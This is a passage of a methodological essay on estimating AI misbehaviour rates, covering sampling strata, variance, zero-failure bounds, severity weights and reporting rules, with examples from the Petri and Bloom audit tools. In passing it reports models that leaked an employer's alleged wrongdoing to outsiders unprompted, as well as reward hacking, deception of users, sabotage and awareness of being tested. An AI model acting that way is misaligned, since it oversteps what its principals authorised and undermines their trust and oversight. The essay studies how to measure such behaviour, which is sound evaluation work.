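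Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) includes a small example of varying factors. Petri is an open-source tool in which researchers write short *seed instructions*, an *auditor* model follows them by playing the user and simulating the tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. In early runs, some models reported an employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The researchers then varied four things: how independently the model worked, whether the company's leaders were involved, whether the documents contained dramatic hints, and whether anyone had done anything wrong. The hints had a measurable effect on only two models, while the other three factors had substantial effects. Some models tried to report a company even when all it had done was dump clean water into the ocean. Anthropic gives a rate for each change separately, so we can't tell whether the leaders' involvement affects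 an assistant, which can simply inform its user, as much as it affects an independent agent.

Comparing levels of a factor also requires keeping everything else the same. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that by default Petri's auditor invents the files, the user's replies and even the scaffold anew in each run. Two runs of the same scenario therefore differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one factor.

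Some factors can't vary independently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates avoidable signs of a test, such as inconsistent tool results, from signs that belong to the task, such as giving a model unusual authority or secret information. The second kind often creates the high stakes. The researchers rewrote the seeds and filtered out implausible moves by the auditor, which reduced expressed awareness of testing by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. Several models also took less unprompted initiative, probably because the opportunity to misbehave now came later and among mundane material, and some models missed it. The researchers meant to change the signs of testing, but they also changed how noticeable the opportunity was.

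### Sampling within strata

"An agent with high stakes and no signs of testing" still describes countless contexts, and even two wordings of one request can have very different rates. Evaluators therefore need many different contexts for each combination. In *stratified sampling*, they divide contexts into groups called *strata*, draw contexts at random within each, and combine the results using stated weights. If W_h is the share of stratum h in the chosen context distribution and r_h is the rate measured there, the estimate of the overall rate is

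R = Σ W_h · r_h, summed over all strata.

If each output comes from a new context and all outputs cost the same, the estimate of the overall incident rate is most precise when the number of outputs from each stratum is proportional to W_h√(r_h(1 − r_h)), where W_h is the stratum's share of use and r_h is its incident rate. Suppose an invented Model A has 90% of its use in chat, 8% in role-play and 2% in agent runs, with 8, 100 and 500 incidents per 100,000 turns respectively. The rule assigns 67% of the outputs to chat, 21% to role-play and 12% to agent runs. For the same precision, this needs about 43% fewer outputs than sampling in proportion to use. The rates aren't known in advance, but a small pilot test or the previous model's results can provide estimates.

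Evaluators may want to sample severe cases even more heavily, to estimate the failure rate in those cases separately. Suppose an agent has the chance to delete important data in one turn in 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 turns would contain only about 10 such cases, so the evaluators draw 5,000 turns from this stratum and 5,000 from everything else. They find 40 failures in the first group (0.8%) and 5 in the second (0.1%), a raw failure rate of 0.45%. Weighting each group by its true share of turns gives an overall rate of 0.001 × 0.8% + 0.999 × 0.1%, or about 0.10%. This is the same correction as in importance sampling, applied to contexts instead of outputs, and it can't correct for a stratum that nobody sampled.

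### More contexts or more outputs

Evaluators also have to choose between testing many contexts once and testing a few contexts many times. If they draw m contexts at random from π and collect k outputs in each, the variance of the estimated overall rate is

(between-context variance)/m + (within-context variance)/(mk).

Suppose the variance is 0.03 between contexts and 0.06 within them, which sum to the variance of a yes-or-no behaviour with an overall rate of 10%. With 1,000 contexts and one output in each, the standard error is √(0.03/1,000 + 0.06/1,000), or 0.0095. With the same number of outputs split evenly across 20 contexts, it is 0.0395. A 95% interval around 10% would extend about 2 percentage points either way in the first case and nearly 8 in the second. Even unlimited outputs from the same 20 contexts would reduce the standard error only to 0.0387.

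When new contexts are expensive, it can be better to take several outputs from each. If a new context costs C times as much as one more output, the best number of outputs per context is √(C × within-context variance / between-context variance), which is 10 for the variances above and C = 50. A budget equal to the cost of 6,000 outputs then covers 100 contexts with 10 outputs each and gives a standard error of 0.019. With one output per context, the same budget covers about 118 contexts and gives a standard error of 0.028.

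The same trade-off appears in Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), another open-source tool from Anthropic, which generates tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes. A "diversity" setting of 0.2 turns a suite of 50 runs into ten distinct scenarios with five versions each. If versions of one scenario vary only as much as repeated outputs do, the variances above give a standard error of 0.065 for this suite and 0.042 for 50 distinct scenarios. When Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues repeated each scenario five times, the scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages. This fits the within-context variance r(c)(1 − r(c)), which is highest when the rate is one half.

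Evaluators can also estimate these parts of the variance from their own data. NIST, the US standards agency, does this in its report AI 800-3 with generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that allows for differences between test items. It tried the method on 22 frontier models and three popular benchmarks.

### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Finding failures requires contexts in which the model does badly, while estimating a failure rate requires contexts in the proportions relevant to that rate. Petri was built for search, and its auditor can rewind a conversation to try another approach or write the beginning of the model's reply. A failure found this way proves that there is a context in which the model fails, but not that users will often create one.

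Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues present Bloom as the tool for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. They tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three suites of 100 runs for each. Bloom's main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of runs in which the judge scores the behaviour at 7 or more out of 10. Separate suites with the same settings mostly gave similar rates.

Bloom writes its scenarios to bring out the behaviour, so an elicitation rate doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The simulated user also continues until it succeeds or runs out of turns. If each turn had an independent 10% chance of success, five turns would give an elicitation rate of 41%. Longer conversations can also lower the rate. Models favoured themselves less in comparisons when they had further turns to reconsider a biased first answer. In the sabotage tests, the system prompt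 told the model to pursue a harmful side goal, so those results don't measure how often a model would begin sabotage by itself.

Suppose a model encourages users' delusions in 40% of runs in a Bloom suite. If similar conversations make up 1 in 10,000 of real use and the model behaves the same way in them, they add 4 incidents per 100,000 conversations, or 400 if they make up 1 in 100. The suite provides no evidence about which frequency is closer to the truth.

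The result also depends on the model that plays the user. In one experiment, a model instructed to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model with most simulated users, but only 1 point higher with GPT-5 as the user. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true prevalence of the behaviours they measure. As a check, they compared ordinary models with copies instructed to show one of ten quirks, and Bloom told them apart for nine of the quirks. This is good evidence that a higher elicitation rate means more of the behaviour, but it doesn't show what rate to expect in use.

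Petri's average scores similarly depend on the mix of seeds. Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds to the original 111. If 10 of the old seeds and 30 of the new ones gave a model an opportunity to deceive, and it deceived in half of those seeds, its deception rate would rise from 5 in 111 (4.5%) to 20 in 181 (11%), even though the model had not changed. Anthropic describes the mix as largely arbitrary and treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models.

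For Petri's January 2026 results, two auditors each ran every seed once on each model, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, and Grok 4 had a high rate of deceiving users. The mix of seeds can change how two models compare if one does better on some seeds and the other does better on the rest. In practice, comparisons seem fairly robust, since Petri's overall ranking closely matched the ranking from everyday WildChat prompts. Rankings on single behaviours may be less stable. When Bloom's developers varied how much reasoning the evaluator model did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased towards itself of four Claude models, but the order of the other three changed.

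More recent work makes the scenarios more realistic. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri to an independent nonprofit in May 2026, when Petri 3.0 was released. This version can run Bloom, and an add-on called Dish runs the model inside its production scaffold, with the real system prompt and tools. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, did not change significantly. Realism may matter little for that behaviour, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise. Even realistic scenarios are not a representative sample, because someone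 chose them to provoke misbehaviour.

Evaluators can use a failure found by search to estimate how often such failures occur. They first describe the kind of context in which it occurred, for example "an agent that can't find the files it was told to delete". Then they draw new contexts that fit the description, without checking beforehand how the model behaves in them, and measure how often it fails. The original failure should not count towards this rate, because the search selected it for being a failure. Finally, they use traffic data or, for a new product, a forecast of its use to estimate how common such contexts are.

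### When a test finds no failures

The bound of roughly 3/n for repeated outputs of one prompt is called the *rule of three*. It holds because the chance of no failures in n independent draws, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when the true rate p is about 3/n. When each draw uses a new context sampled from π, the bound applies to the overall rate R(π), but only for that π.

Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 turns with 90% chat, 8% role-play and 2% agent runs, and find no failures. They can rule out an overall rate above 0.1% for that mix. But the sample contains only about 60 agent runs, so the failure rate in agent runs could be as high as 5%. For a customer with 40% agent runs, the same result is compatible with an overall rate of 2%, which is 20 times the original bound. The bound also doesn't cover contexts missing from the sample, such as the use of a tool the company adds next month.

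The draws also have to be independent. If a model always misbehaves in some contexts and never in others, 50 outputs from each of 20 contexts are no more informative than one from each. The bound is then about 14%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent outputs would give. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 6/n.

### Who sets the weights

For a developer that wants to predict the number of incidents, the natural weights are how often each context occurs. Frequency treats all incidents as equally bad, however. To include severity, evaluators can multiply each rate by the harm an average incident does there:

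expected harm = Σ π(c) · r(c) · s(c), summed over all contexts c,

where s(c) is the severity. At the 90/8/2 weights, the invented Models A and B have almost the same overall rate. If an incident in an agent run does ten times as much harm as any other, A's expected harm is 115 per 100,000 turns and B's is 37, counting an ordinary incident as 1. B is already safer by this measure once an agent incident counts as about 6% worse than the others.

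People disagree much more about severity than about frequency. A developer can count its agent runs, but it has no special authority to decide how many invented facts are as bad as one deleted database. It should publish context frequencies, misbehaviour rates and severity weights separately, rather than only a combined figure, so that readers can substitute their own severity weights.

Even frequencies are uncertain for a new product. Evaluators can define a set of plausible context distributions and report the highest and lowest overall rates they produce, rather than choose one forecast. The table gives these rates for Models A and B, using mixes of the two sets of weights from the original example.

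| Chat / role-play / agent runs | Model A, per 100,000 turns | Model B, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 8 / 2% | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| 80 / 8.5 / 11.5% | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| 70 / 9 / 21% | 119.6 | 32.4 |
| 50 / 10 / 40% | 214 | 39 |

The report would give a range of 25 to 214 for A and 26 to 39 for B. R(π) is a weighted average, so its highest and lowest values are always at the two ends, and evaluators don't need to check the mixes in between. The choice isn't close, even though the ranges overlap. A has the lower rate only within the first 0.3% of the way from the top row to the bottom one. Wrongly choosing B would add at most 0.5 incidents per 100,000 turns, while wrongly choosing A could add 175.

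The main objection to this approach is that the result depends on who defines "plausible". If the set includes every possible distribution, the highest overall rate is the rate in the worst single context, and almost any model will look very unsafe once somebody finds a jailbreak. If the set is very narrow, the range understates the uncertainty. Developers have the best data on use but also a reason to prefer favourable weights, so a regulator could fix a few standard mixes that all developers have to report. These could include one for each group that an average might hide, such as teenagers or people with serious financial problems.

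### What a safety claim should name

Evaluators who report a misbehaviour rate should state the exact model version, the contexts and how they were sampled, the weight given to each context, the elicitation effort, the grader and the uncertainty. For example, they could write, "Version 2.1 took a forbidden action in 50 of 10,000 agent runs (0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 0.7%). Each run used a different task drawn at random from last month's coding sessions, with one attempt, no jailbreak and the output filter off. The grader caught 46 of 50 violations that people had identified."

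The interval in such a claim covers only random sampling error, not analysts' choices about which models and benchmarks to include and how to treat unreadable answers. Gringras defined 18 combinations of these three choices, and a wider set of 384 combinations of nine choices, to see how much the results depended on them. A developer could do the same for its choice of graders and weights.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for much of this information. Developers who sign it agree to send a "Model Report" to the EU's AI Office before they release a model that could pose systemic risks. The next table compares the six items with the code's list of contents for that report.

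| Item | What the Model Report has to describe |
|---|---|
| Model version | Versions on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ |
| Contexts | Tests and tasks, the system prompt, and how scores compare across evaluation settings |
| Weights | Past and expected use of the model |
| Effort | How evaluators elicited the behaviour |
| Grader | How evaluators scored the tests |
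| Uncertainty | Uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model |

The list doesn't require developers to connect expected use to the scores. A developer could describe its users and its test results in separate chapters without calculating a rate for the expected mix of users. The final risk estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". Developers must also define their risk levels in terms of capabilities, but they can choose whether to include propensities. The code is stricter about elicitation effort. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix requires elicitation to match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model.

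Developers must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Reading these samples can reveal a faulty grader or an absurd scenario, just as reading raw answers exposed the scoring error in Gringras's side experiment. Five samples are nearly useless for checking a failure rate, since five clean ones rule out only rates above 45%.

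American guidance is voluntary and less settled. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, its draft guidance for automated benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Evaluators would have to settle the weights in the first stage, because choosing a benchmark means choosing a mix of contexts. A separate NIST draft, AI 200-2, covers tests that organisations design for their own purposes. Comments on it closed on 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). International guidance is also incomplete. The July 2026 document on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, excludes adversarial testing and the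 interpretation of results.

The system cards that developers published in 2026 provide some of the six items for some tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports tests on replayed conversations, so the weights come from past traffic, at least for ordinary chat. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The results let readers compare models but don't give rates for real use. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports counts of the out-of-scope attacks in AISI's tests for both versions of the instructions, so readers can calculate the uncertainty of each rate. To combine these rates into one for their own use, readers would also need to know how often their instructions resemble each version.
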